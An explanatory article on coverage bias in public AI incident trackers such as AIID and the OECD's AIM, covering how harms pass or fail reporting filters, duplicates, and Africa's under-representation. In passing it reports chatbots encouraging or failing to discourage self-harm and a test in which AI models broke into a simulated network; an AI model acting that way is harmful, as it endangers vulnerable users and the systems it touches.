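# Coverage bias in the evidence used to judge AI harms

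## What the evidence on AI harms consists of and how policy uses it

AI harms are injuries, losses and violations of rights to which an artificial intelligence (AI) system has contributed. Examples include a wrongful arrest after a false facial recognition match and savings lost to a caller using a cloned voice. No authority counts all of these harms. Some laws, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, require companies to report certain serious cases to officials, but *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that these duties are narrow. Neither law requires anyone to publish the reports. Governments and researchers therefore rely on three kinds of public material: incident trackers, literature reviews and risk taxonomies.

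An incident tracker is a public database of events in which an AI system reportedly caused or nearly caused harm. A typical entry, Incident 1566 in the AI Incident Database (AIID), is dated 27 November 2025 and describes a resident of Indore, India, who reportedly lost 1.83 lakh rupees (about $2,000) after an AI-generated voice impersonated a relative. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists it with 147 other incidents that the database added between May and July 2026.

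A literature review collects published studies and summarises the conclusions they support. A prominent example is Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which independent experts wrote with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Each finding in it has a citation. For example, it cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent.

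A risk taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting AI risks or harms. The MIT AI Risk Repository, for instance, has seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as "Unfair Discrimination and Misrepresentation". A taxonomy contains no events or counts, but it still matters as evidence because people who use it to sort incidents can only count the harms for which it has a category.

### The main trackers

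Four trackers appear repeatedly in research on AI incidents. Human editors build AIID from reports that contributors submit. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), a database that software compiles from news articles. AIAAIC is an independent repository of incidents and controversies. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify AIID's records and doesn't collect its own.

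The definitions in the table follow Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The sizes come from Atherton for AIID, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* for AIM, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* for the MIT tracker. The AIAAIC figure is the number of entries that *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew from it, so the full repository may be larger.

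| Tracker | Who runs it | What counts as an incident | Latest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit | Alleged harm, or a near miss, to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system | Incident numbers up to 1618 (July 2026) |
| AIM | OECD | An event in which AI leads to injury, disrupted critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment; a "hazard" is an event that plausibly could lead there | About 19,533 incidents and hazards (December 2026) |
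| AIAAIC | Independent public-interest project | A sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm | 1,478 entries (March 2026) |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | MIT AI Risk Initiative, with software from Arcola AI | Same as AIID | 1,600 incidents (November 2026) |

Earlier in 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in AIID, and 9,218 incidents plus 5,312 hazards in AIM. The OECD's AIM page showed about 17,048 incidents and hazards by mid-September and had added about 2,500 more by the start of December, or roughly 30 a day. At that rate, AIM adds as many records in about five days as AIID added in three months. Both projects rely on much the same press coverage of much the same events, so the gap between their totals comes mostly from their methods. That alone is reason to be wary of treating either total as a measure of harm.

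The definitions also differ in ways that affect which events are counted. AIID counts near misses as incidents. The OECD uses the word only for harm that has happened and classes the rest as hazards. That category is so broad that AIM's hazards for 1 December 2026 include a former OpenAI researcher's warning that superintelligent AI could collapse global asset values. AIAAIC requires an event to be sudden and to become public, so its definition excludes slow harms and harms that nobody hears about, however carefully the data are collected.

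### Coverage bias and the relation between records and harms

Coverage bias is distortion that arises because some harms are more likely than others to enter the evidence base. A uniform undercount would not produce it. If every AI harm had the same 5% chance of being recorded, the totals would be far too low, but the share of harms attributed to each country, sector and group of victims would be about right.

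Three other faults can spoil the same data, and the remedies differ, so it pays to keep them apart.

- Wrong coding puts a real record under the wrong label. On 1 December 2026 AIM carried a single entry that combined a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network in the UK with real breaches of Canadian government systems. AIM's automated explanation treated the simulated break-in as realised harm. A separate entry that day covered what looks like the same Canadian breach, so the entry probably double-counts as well.
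- A false report describes a harm that did not happen, or one in which AI played no part. AIID's titles are full of "reportedly" and "purportedly" for this reason.
- Random error is the scatter that chance produces in any count. It shrinks, relative to the total, as records pile up.

More records do nothing for coverage bias, as a little arithmetic makes plain. Call the chance that a harm of a given kind ends up as a record its inclusion probability. Then, leaving aside duplicates and false reports,

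expected records = harms that occurred × inclusion probability.

Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 harms in each of two regions. The inclusion probability is 10% in the first, which has a busy English-language press, and 1% in the second. The expected number of records in the tracker is then 1,000 × 0.10 = 100 for the first region and 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 for the second. A reader of the tracker would conclude that AI is ten times as harmful in the first region, although the same number of harms occurred in both. Chance cannot explain the gap, because if each harm enters the database independently, the counts will usually fall between about 80 and 120 in the first region and between about 4 and 16 in the second. A larger sample would not help, because with 10,000 harms in each region the expected counts would be 1,000 and 100, which is still a ratio of ten to one.

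Dividing the counts by their inclusion probabilities would recover 1,000 in both cases, but hardly anyone knows those probabilities. Some data suggest they can be very low. In the ten-country survey, 2.2% of 16,000 respondents, or about 350 people, reported being the subject of generated intimate images. Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 lists 12 incidents worldwide under synthetic sexual abuse. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a single incident can have hundreds of victims and the survey wasn't confined to those three months. Even so, adjusting for these differences seems unlikely to bring the figures close.

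The chance that a harm is recorded also changes, sometimes because of one person's decision. At least 15 of the 148 incidents in that same roundup concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that reports about manipulated media around an election there prompted a closer look at the local press, and then a search for older cases that outlets abroad had ignored. Nothing suggests that Kosovo accounts for a tenth of the world's AI harms, but for a few months its harms were much more likely to be recorded than its neighbours'. Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as measures of frequency.

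### How policy documents use the counts

The OECD built AIM for policy from the start. Its launch statement promised "real-time evidence to support policy and regulatory decisions about AI", under a heading that said AI incidents were increasing rapidly worldwide, and called media-reported incidents the tip of the iceberg. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* repeats the aim of providing an evidence base for policy and says that the records are probably only a subset of what happens. AIM's front page now says that incidents have been getting more media attention but that their share of all AI news has gone down, which is in some tension with the launch heading.

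The OECD is more careful in later work about what it is measuring. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's records into 14 themes and describes which take up a growing or shrinking share of media coverage. AIM's data can support these claims because they are about the news.

Bengio and colleagues use AIM in their chapter on AI-generated content and crime. They chart its events involving content generation and report in the caption that the monthly number has "increased significantly since 2021". In the surrounding text, they acknowledge that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-enabled crime is limited, and that most of the evidence on harm from fake content comes from incident databases such as AIID and AIM "rather than systematic measurement or population-level studies". A minister who skims the chapter is likely to remember the increase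 and miss these caveats.

Many general readers see AIID's numbers through Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), a chart of yearly totals from 2012 to 2024 obtained through Stanford's AI Index. Its caveat is that AIID relies on public media reports, so the true number is probably higher. This is correct, but it doesn't address whether the trend is accurate. An undercount distorts the trend only if it changes over time, in which case it could create a trend or hide one. According to the page, AIID also keeps adding incidents for past years, so the totals for the most recent years are likely to grow.

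Press reports of the figures include even fewer caveats. In TIME, Booth (2026) took the 50% year-over-year rise in AIID's counts from 2022 to 2024 as a sign that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer. Booth did say that the counts were of reports, and described the database as a crowd-sourced repository of media coverage. Researchers also use trackers to check on companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that firms disclose in filings to the US securities regulator, and acknowledges as a limitation that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI actors.

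Relying on the trackers is understandable. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk in government, industry and research, and found that they consistently wanted to know which harms are becoming more frequent or more severe. The trackers are the closest thing to a publicly available answer.

### Four claims, and what each needs

People use this evidence to support four claims: that a harm exists, that it is more or less common than other harms, that it is rising, and that it is absent. Each requires a different assumption about the inclusion probability.

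One sound record is enough to show that a harm exists. If the report from Indore is true, criminals have used cloned voices to defraud people in India, however many similar cases went unrecorded. A false report could undermine that claim, but low coverage hardly affects it. The same is mostly true of claims about the minimum amount of harm. Mengesha and colleagues treat incident databases as a lower bound on harm, and think this reasonable even for a database that counts some incidents twice, given how much goes unreported.

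Incident counts can show which harms are more common only if each kind of harm is equally likely to be recorded, or if the differences in likelihood are known. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that deepfake video generation is the most common primary purpose among the AI systems in AIID's incidents. This may reflect how often deepfakes do harm, but it may also reflect that a fake video of a politician makes a better news story than a skewed credit score. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which pools 1,331 incidents involving children from AIID, AIM and AIAAIC, states that acute and socially alarming events are likely to crowd out slow harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Pooling the three trackers does not correct this if all three under-record the same harms.

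A claim that harm is rising can survive a low inclusion probability, provided it stays the same over time. It also has to specify what is rising. The number of harms is itself a product of exposure (the number of people, uses or decisions in which a harm could have occurred) and the rate of harm per exposure. So

expected records = exposure × harm rate × inclusion probability,

and a doubling of any one of the three doubles the count.

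Mengesha and colleagues asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when US users sought support, and found that the trend depended on the measure. A search of AIM gave 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Using OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use, they then estimated that conversations with a bad response rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while all relevant conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The share with a bad response therefore fell from roughly 60% to 33%. Harm grew almost tenfold by the raw count of entries and by two thirds by the estimated number of bad conversations, but it fell by nearly half per conversation. The estimates are rough, since they extend one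 company's rates to every chatbot, and the team's own simulation gave only 58.6% weight to the conclusion that use was growing while harm per use was falling. The raw count is still the least reliable measure, because nearly all its entries were duplicates or general stories.

It is unclear whether coverage bias overstates or understates trends in AI harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance that uses AIID as one of its incident series, describes two opposing effects. As AI use grows, public interest brings in more reports, which inflates the trend. But as AI becomes routine, each failure becomes less newsworthy, which flattens it. The paper suggests that the second effect heavily dominates, in which case a rising count would understate the rise in harm. For now this is only a suspicion, too uncertain to base a forecast on.

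The hardest claim to support is that a harm is absent, because the inclusion probability must be high enough that a real harm would have been recorded. Suppose 100 harms of some kind occur and each has a 1% chance of being recorded. The chance that the database contains none of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. An empty category rules out a given number of harms with 95% confidence only if that many harms would have produced about three records on average. An empty category is therefore compatible with up to about 28 harms if the inclusion probability is 10%, and with nearly 300 if it is 1%.

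MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* shows no more than three incidents under "Socioeconomic & Environmental" in any year from 2015 to 2025. These low counts don't show that AI has done little harm to jobs or the environment. If a thousand employers each hire one clerk fewer, their decisions do not generate an incident report. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* warns that its severity scale rates individual incidents and so misses harms that build up across many events, such as labour displacement.

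### The defence from learning

The people who run trackers have a good reply to much of this. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) write in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that AIID aims to make similar incidents less likely to recur. They model it on practice in other fields, above all the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities that security engineers share. An engineer who reads about a flaw there wants to know how it works and whether their own product has it, and can fix it even if the catalogue isn't a fair sample of all flaws. By the same reasoning, a database meant for learning needs varied, well-documented cases but need not be representative.

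The defence holds for claims that a harm exists. It fails when someone uses the records to claim that one harm is more common than another, that a harm is becoming more or less common, or that a harm is absent. Those claims are about the whole population of harms, and a collection of instructive cases is not a sample of that population.

The qualities that make an incident database good for learning can make it worse for counting. Paeth and colleagues note that the same system can fail many people in nearly the same way, and that a database has to decide whether to record every instance or be selective. AIID proposed a category for these repeats, called "variants", which would link each new case to a known incident with the same causes. An engineer learns little from yet another voice-clone scam, but someone deciding how much to spend on fraud prevention needs to know how many there were.

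The defence is also incomplete on its own terms, because engineers can learn only from failures that someone has recorded. If a speech recognition system fails in a particular way only for speakers of Amharic, and no Amharic-language report reaches an editor, the database will not help anyone prevent the next case. Engineers also need to know the relative frequency of failures, since a team with a limited budget will want to fix the common ones first.

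## Tracing how a harm does or does not enter a database

Suppose the speech recogniser that fails Amharic speakers garbles a call to an ambulance service. An editor at AIID will hear of it only if someone notices the failure, blames the software, keeps a record of it and tells a person who publishes it. AIID then has to find the publication and accept it. Mengesha and colleagues describe this path as a funnel with six filters, any one of which can keep a harm out of the database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope.

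Mengesha and colleagues contrast two hypothetical cases. In one, an American chatbot produces a shocking output that goes viral, and the company issues a public statement. In the other, a lender outside the English-speaking world uses a credit-scoring model that gives lower scores to applicants from particular postcodes, and eventually replaces it without anyone having named the pattern. They describe each case in only a sentence, so whether it would pass a particular filter is partly inference, but none of the obstacles is unusual.

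### The six filters

A harm can be detected only if someone can see it. The chatbot's output appears on a user's screen, and nobody needs expertise to find it shocking. An applicant who is refused a loan sees the refusal, but can't see that it was unfair without knowing that people with the same income and history a few streets away got better terms. Seeing this harm requires comparing many decisions, which usually only the lender can do.

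Attribution means recognising the harm as an AI failure. The chatbot's words clearly came from an AI system, but the applicant may get a letter that doesn't mention a model. This filter can exclude even harms that victims noticed and reported. Mengesha and colleagues cite FBI figures on investment fraud in the US, where victims made about 73,000 complaints in 2025. Only about 4,400 of the complaints mentioned AI, but about 62,000 concerned a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The true number involving AI is unknown but probably well above 4,400. More evidence does not always settle the matter, because attribution depends on whether the harm would have happened without the system, and Paeth and colleagues warn that this is sometimes impossible to determine.

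Recording means that a trace of the harm exists and survives. Thousands of people have screenshots of the chatbot's output on their phones, so the company can't delete them. The evidence against the credit model is in the lender's own logs and may be lost when the lender changes systems. Paeth and colleagues note that logs can lack the detail needed to show what a system did, and that someone may destroy or corrupt them. Some facts would therefore stay missing even if the law required companies to report every incident.

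Disclosure happens when the record reaches someone who reports it. The chatbot's user posts the screenshot, and the company's statement confirms it. The lender, however, has good reason to keep quiet. McGregor, AIID's founder, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that a company that documents harms from its AI creates evidence that plaintiffs could obtain in court. This risk became more concrete in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a social media addiction trial, with roughly 2,000 other lawsuits awaiting the outcome. Many companies collect user complaints and bug reports but don't call them harms or incidents. McGregor thinks governments also hold back, because collecting data that increases the liabilities of powerful companies is a much harder political fight than collecting data on security flaws.

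Voluntary disclosure has been rare. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 163 reports that AIID's editors had tagged as responses to incidents and found that only five were official, proactive statements from a company that had built or deployed the system. Victims often don't report harm either. Surveys from 2005 to 2017, cited by Mengesha and colleagues, suggest that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Fraud victims at least have a chance of finding out that they were cheated, which most people refused a loan by the credit model would never have.

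Capture is when a database picks up the report. English-language outlets will run the chatbot story many times, so AIM's software and AIID's contributors get many chances to find it. In the credit case no journalist writes a story, so there is nothing to find. Capture can fail even for harms that victims have reported to the authorities. When Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search AIID for deepfake investment scams that cost US residents money in 2025, they found 21 incidents, compared with the 4,400 fraud complaints that mentioned AI. The gap is very large, although the two numbers aren't directly comparable because one AIID incident can cover many victims.

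Scope is the fit between the report and the database's definition of an incident. As Wei and Heim (2025) noted in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, there was still no consensus definition in July 2025, so each tracker sets its own. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors that a false or offensive chatbot reply isn't automatically an incident, and that they should look for consequences, such as psychological injury or someone relying on the reply. This filter could therefore exclude the chatbot case if the output only shocked people.

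The credit model would qualify if a source identified a group whom it had refused or penalised. If the source showed only a statistical disparity, editors following the guide would file it as an "issue", AIID's term for a hazard that nobody has yet tied to a specific event. This rule is sensible for a catalogue of events, but a postcode penalty would probably come to light through statistics, so the rule most affects the kind of harm that the earlier filters already tend to exclude.

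Many real cases fall between these two. Mengesha and colleagues give a moderate inclusion probability to algorithmic bias that reaches the courts, incidents that academic surveys uncover, and terrorism-related incidents that governments keep quiet for national security reasons.

### How small disadvantages compound

A harm has to pass every filter, so its inclusion probability is a product:

inclusion probability = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

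Here each p is the chance that a harm passes one filter, given that it has passed all the earlier ones. If every p is 0.9, the database records 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the harms. If every p is 0.5, it records 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Harms of the first kind are only 1.8 times as likely to pass each filter, but 34 times as likely to be recorded. Even lowering every p from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the recorded share by about half, to 26%.

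These pass rates are invented for illustration.

 

Whatever the true pass rates are, repairing one filter helps less than one might hope. If machine translation raised the pass rate for capture from 0.5 to 0.9 and the other five stayed at 0.5, the share recorded would rise from 1.6% to 2.8%. If the pass rate at any filter is zero, as in the credit case when no journalist writes the story, improving the others would not increase that share.

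Harm to a victim with money, a lawyer and fluent English is more likely to pass almost every filter. Suppose there are six filters, and half of all harms pass each one with probability 0.9 while the other half pass with probability 0.1. The database would record about 27% of harms, compared with 1.6% if every harm had the average probability of 0.5, and nearly all the records would come from the first half. A database can therefore have decent coverage overall but almost none for some groups.

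A case from Westfield, New Jersey, which Richards and colleagues describe in detail, shows how much an advantage can increase coverage of a harm. In 2023 parents learned that AI-generated nude images of girls at the local high school had circulated among students. The police recovered no images, which made the case weak at the recording filter. But parents organised, a 14-year-old student and her mother lobbied in Washington, and the story received press coverage as far away as the UK. AIID's entry eventually had 21 tagged responses.

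### How AIM collects its records

 AIM's raw material comes from Event Registry, a news monitoring platform that processes over 150,000 articles a day. It groups articles about the same happening into "events" and tags them with concepts. Since November 2024, according to the OECD, AIM has handled these events in five steps:

1. The software retrieves events with AI-related tags, such as "machine learning", "facial recognition" or "self-driving car". There are about 1,000 of these a day.
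2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads each event's summary and removes those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o, then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article in the event by its content. The event takes the most common label among its articles, and drops out if none of them describes an incident or hazard.
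4. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and metadata, including the country, harm type and severity. It works from the top three articles, each from a different outlet, which the software ranks by the outlet's standing in its own country.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini judges whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, AIM creates a new entry.

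The process runs daily on events from the previous one to four days, and AIM keeps adding articles to an event for four days. The OECD reports an average of about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another, and AIM's growth this autumn fits the higher figure. At either rate, the process excludes at least 97% of AI-tagged events. Most of them should be excluded, since much AI news is about products and share prices.

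Errors in the first two steps are the most serious for coverage, because no later step can undo them. If a newspaper writes about a bank's "scoring formula" and never mentions AI, the event may not get an AI tag. If the small model wrongly discards an event, the larger one never processes it. The ranking of outlets in the fourth step matters less for coverage, since the event is already in the database by then, but it means the best-known outlets shape how AIM describes a harm.

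OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the classifier AIM used before November 2024, which looked for sentences linking a pair of named entities, such as Tesla and Autopilot, to an AI incident. It would have had little to detect in a story that named neither a lender nor the formula it used. On a test set of 339 examples, the classifier found 90% of the incidents, and 89% of the examples it flagged were correct. These figures cover only text that had already reached the news, and the OECD's description of the current method gives no equivalent figures.

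The OECD is now re-annotating the older records with the new method. This makes the records more consistent, but it can't restore events that the old classifier missed. Some of the change in AIM's counts across November 2024 may therefore come from the change in method.

The amount of AI news has also changed. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an OECD presentation, reported that the number of incidents was rising while their share of all detected AI events remained stable. More AI news could produce this pattern by generating more records, but growth in the use of AI could produce it too. The stable share doesn't settle which explanation is right.

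### How AIID collects its records

AIID's process starts with reports that people submit, rather than with a news feed. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, it had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and 934 were anonymous. The named contributors averaged 40 submissions each, but Richards and colleagues found that most submitters had sent in a single report and a handful had sent in hundreds. The most prolific were current or former AIID editors.

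Most contributors come across an incident in an article and then submit it. Some set up keyword alerts or run searches, and some use language models and Google Translate to cover sources in other languages. What enters the database therefore depends heavily on what a small group of people happens to read, so one editor's interest could produce the cluster of cases from Kosovo. Richards and colleagues suspect a similar cause for AIID's many entries on police technology, including seven on ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. A small team of editors had submitted many of those reports.

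A human editor then decides what to do with each submission. Under the guide by Atherton and McGregor, which took its current form on 1 October 2026, the editor first saves the source as a "report" and searches for an existing incident about the same event. A new incident has to pass five tests:

- There is a specific event, or a traceable series of events.
- The source establishes that an AI system was involved.
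- The harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without that system.
- Someone or something suffered harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, or came credibly close to it.
- At least one source supports the essential facts.

The first test excludes most slow and diffuse harms, and the third can exclude cases in which nobody outside the company knows what the system did. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge the resulting skew and warn editors against overrepresenting English-language, highly publicised or easily searchable incidents. They advise editors to search local outlets and regulators' notices, and to use non-English search terms, "when feasible", which depends on how much time the editors have.

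The criteria for inclusion also change. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as adaptive, with rules added as new kinds of cases arrive. This is reasonable when the technology changes so fast, but it means that an event rejected in 2021 might be accepted today, or the reverse.

The number of reports attached to an incident in AIID reflects the effort of the people who submit them at least as much as the effort of the press. In March 2025 AIID had 4,743 reports on 962 incidents, with between 1 and 58 per incident. AIID's creators originally expected the count to measure interest in an incident, but Richards and colleagues found that it doesn't, because one prolific submitter often supplies many of the reports. One such submitter told the researchers about stopping a search when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when time ran out.

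All of this also applies to the MIT AI Incident Tracker, because it takes its records from AIID. If MIT's figures and AIID's show the same pattern, they are not independent evidence for it.

### Duplicates and composite stories

Trackers miss some harms because of these filters, but they also count some harms more than once. In AIM the main cause is the four-day window. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events, and the comparison with existing entries evidently doesn't catch all of them. Mengesha and colleagues note that coverage of an incident often continues for months or years, as first reports give way to analysis. If the press reports a death in March, a lawsuit over it in August and a settlement in January, AIM could have three entries. Under AIID's rules, the lawsuit and the settlement are further reports on the original incident.

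Duplicate entries add to the bias from missing harms rather than offsetting it, because they favour the harms already most likely to be included. A case attracts months of coverage when the victim has a lawyer, the company is famous and the local press is large. Suppose harms with a 53% chance of inclusion generate three entries each once recorded, and harms with a 1.6% chance generate one. The first group would then be overrepresented about 100-fold relative to the second, instead of 34-fold.

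AIM's filters also let through many composite stories as single incidents. Composite stories are articles about a pattern, such as a feature on chatbots and teenage suicide that mentions several deaths, or a warning from a professional body. They and duplicates are why so few of AIM's entries on chatbots and self-harm were individual cases.

AIID's editors screen for discrete events, but some composites are included too. For the same question, Mengesha and colleagues found 12 matching AIID incidents in 2025, of which six were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests, and three were composites. Their language model estimated that the matching entries represented 2 instances of harm in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two composites, one of them based on OpenAI's figures for users showing signs of suicidal thoughts. The estimate for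 the 21 incidents of deepfake investment fraud had an even wider range, from 23 to 970,166 instances.

A composite can therefore inflate a count by adding an incident where there may be no new event, or deflate it by reducing many harms to a single row. AIID has one entry for a US regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, and one for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused many families of fraud using a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues discuss whether each family's experience should count as its own incident, but reach no clear answer. They also blame journalists' habit of merging events into a larger narrative, which often removes the details an editor would need to separate them.

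AIID's current guide deliberately allows entries to overlap. A disinformation campaign can have its own entry while one video from that campaign has another, provided each is useful to look up separately and the editor links the two. This helps readers searching for the video, but anyone counting incidents needs to check the links first to avoid double counting.

### Questions to ask before using a tracker

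Most of these questions take minutes to answer from a tracker's documentation. The third and the last require looking at the records.

- **Where do the reports come from?** AIM uses only news articles for now, although the OECD plans to add public submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions. AIID also takes legal filings, academic papers and social media posts. A new type of source will raise the counts even if harm stays the same.
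- **Who or what rejects reports, and how often wrongly?** An accuracy figure for the records that got in reveals nothing about the ones that didn't.
- **What does one row represent?** Read 50 rows at random and note how many describe a single event, a repeat of another row, or a general trend.
- **When did the method change?** Look for new software, new editorial rules and new search efforts, and treat any jump near those dates with suspicion.
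- **Which date does a row carry?** AIID prefers the date of the event and uses the date of a lawsuit or an article only as a fallback. A tracker that dates rows by news coverage will place old harms in the year they reached court.
- **Do old records change?** AIID's editors revise entries and merge duplicate names, so a company's total can move without any new incident. Write down the date of the download.
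- **Can you get all the data?** AIID publishes full snapshots. AIM's website exports at most 100 results at a time, so Mengesha and colleagues had to stitch several downloads together.
- **Would the harm you care about have got in?** Find a few confirmed cases from somewhere else, such as court files or a local newspaper, and search for them. If they are missing, work back through the six filters until you find where they dropped out.

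## Measuring which countries and languages are missing

Searching a tracker for a few confirmed cases can show that it misses harms in a country, but not how large the gap is or whether other countries have the same one. The representation ratio measures both. It is a group's share of the records divided by its share of a stated baseline, such as population. A ratio of 1 means the group has as many records as expected for its size, and a ratio of 0.1 means it has a tenth as many. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) calculates this ratio for use of the chatbot Claude and gives Singapore a value of 4.5, using the working-age population as the baseline.

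### Computing the ratio

1. **Choose what "country" means.** A record can belong to the country where the harm happened, the country of the company that built the system, or the country of the outlet that reported it. Only the first shows whose harms are missing. A count by developer will look American wherever the victims live, because American companies make most of the widely used chatbots.
2. **Tabulate the records.** Fix the dates, remove duplicates, and give records with no country, or with several, their own rows instead of dropping them.
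3. **Choose a baseline** that covers the same places and years. "Africa" and "Sub-Saharan Africa" are easy to confuse here, because some datasets group Egypt, Algeria and Morocco with the Middle East.
4. **Divide** the share of records by the share of the baseline.
5. **State the uncertainty**, including how far the answer moves if you make the earlier choices differently.

Africa makes a good worked example. From February 2020 to July 2026, as Iradukunda (2026) reports in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, African countries accounted for about 1.3% of incidents in AIM and 4.2% of records in AIID. More than 1.5 billion people live in Africa, about 18% of a world population of roughly 8.3 billion. So

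AIM: 1.3 / 18 = 0.07

AIID: 4.2 / 18 = 0.23

Per head, Africa has about a fourteenth of the expected records in AIM and just under a quarter in AIID.

Sampling error adds little uncertainty to these figures. The standard error of a share s among n records is √(s(1 − s)/n). If AIID has about 1,500 records for the period, 4.2% is 63 of them, and the 95% interval is 3.2% to 5.2%, which gives a ratio of 0.18 to 0.29. For AIM, with about 10,000 incidents, the interval for the ratio is 0.06 to 0.08. However, the formula assumes that records are added independently, and they aren't. If one editor spent a month on African newspapers and added 15 incidents, AIID's share would rise to 5.1%, almost the top of the interval.

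Of the 20 newest entries in AIM at the start of December 2026, the OECD page labelled eight as American and two as Egyptian. That gives Africa 10% of the records and a ratio of 0.56, much higher than 0.07. But the exact 95% interval for two records in 20 runs from about 1% to 32%, so the sample is too small to show whether Africa is under- or over-represented.

### Records with no country, or several

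The same 20 entries also show that the country labels are unreliable. A warning about a global collapse in asset prices has no country label. The entry that combines a simulated break-in in the UK with real breaches in Canada is labelled only as British. AIM assigns a UN report on traffickers' use of deepfakes to Romania, presumably because the articles about it were Romanian. A language model picks the country from only three articles, so mistakes like these are unsurprising.

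Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that AIID had no country field in May 2024, so anyone who wanted a regional share had to work out locations from the text. Iradukunda doesn't describe how locations were determined for the 4.2% figure. AIAAIC has a country field, but it mixes where an incident began with where it had the most effect.

Missing labels matter most for groups with small shares. Suppose 5% of AIM's records had no country. Africa's true share would be 1.4% (1.3 / 0.95) if those records were spread like the rest, and 6.3% if they were all African. The second case is far-fetched, but including the blank rows in the table lets readers see the full range of possible shares. Checking 50 of the blanks by hand could narrow that range.

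Harms that cross borders also need a counting rule. Iradukunda describes a July 2026 report on how Boko Haram, a terrorist group active around Lake Chad, used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks and design weapons. The case belongs to the United States and China if counted by developer, but could belong to Nigeria, Niger, Chad and Cameroon if counted by place of harm. Giving each of these four countries a full record makes national shares add up to more than 100%, while giving each a quarter keeps the total right but makes a serious case look minor in all of them. The choice does not affect a continental share, which is one reason to prefer regions when records are few.

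### Changing the baseline

Population is a crude stand-in for exposure, because someone who has never used a chatbot can't come to depend on one. The obvious alternative is to count AI users, and the most complete estimates come from Microsoft. In *Measuring AI Diffusion*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from the share of Windows users who visit AI sites such as ChatGPT, then adjusted it for each country's access to computers and use of phones. They estimated that 15% of working-age people used AI worldwide, and between 6% and 13% in most African countries.

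If about 9% of working-age Africans use AI, compared with 15% of working-age people worldwide, and Africa has a sixth of the world's working-age people, then its share of AI users is 1/6 × 9/15, or 10%. Its share of internet users is similar. Misra and colleagues' figures imply that 39% of Nigerians, 36% of Kenyans and 73% of Egyptians are online. If about 40% of all Africans are online, compared with two thirds of people worldwide, Africa has around 11% of internet users.

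| Baseline | Africa's share of it | Ratio in AIM | Ratio in AIID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 18% | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Internet users | 11% | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| AI users, at 9% of working-age Africans | 10% | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| AI users, at 6% | 7% | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| AI users, at 13% | 14% | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Using AI users instead of population as the baseline nearly doubles both ratios, a far bigger change than chance would produce, but Africa is still well below 1 in every row. Newer data hardly change this. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) raises the world figure for AI use to 17.8%, and iAfrica, citing the same release, puts Nigeria's at 10.1%, so Nigerians are still a little under 60% as likely as the average person to use AI. South Africa, at 23.1%, is well above the world average.

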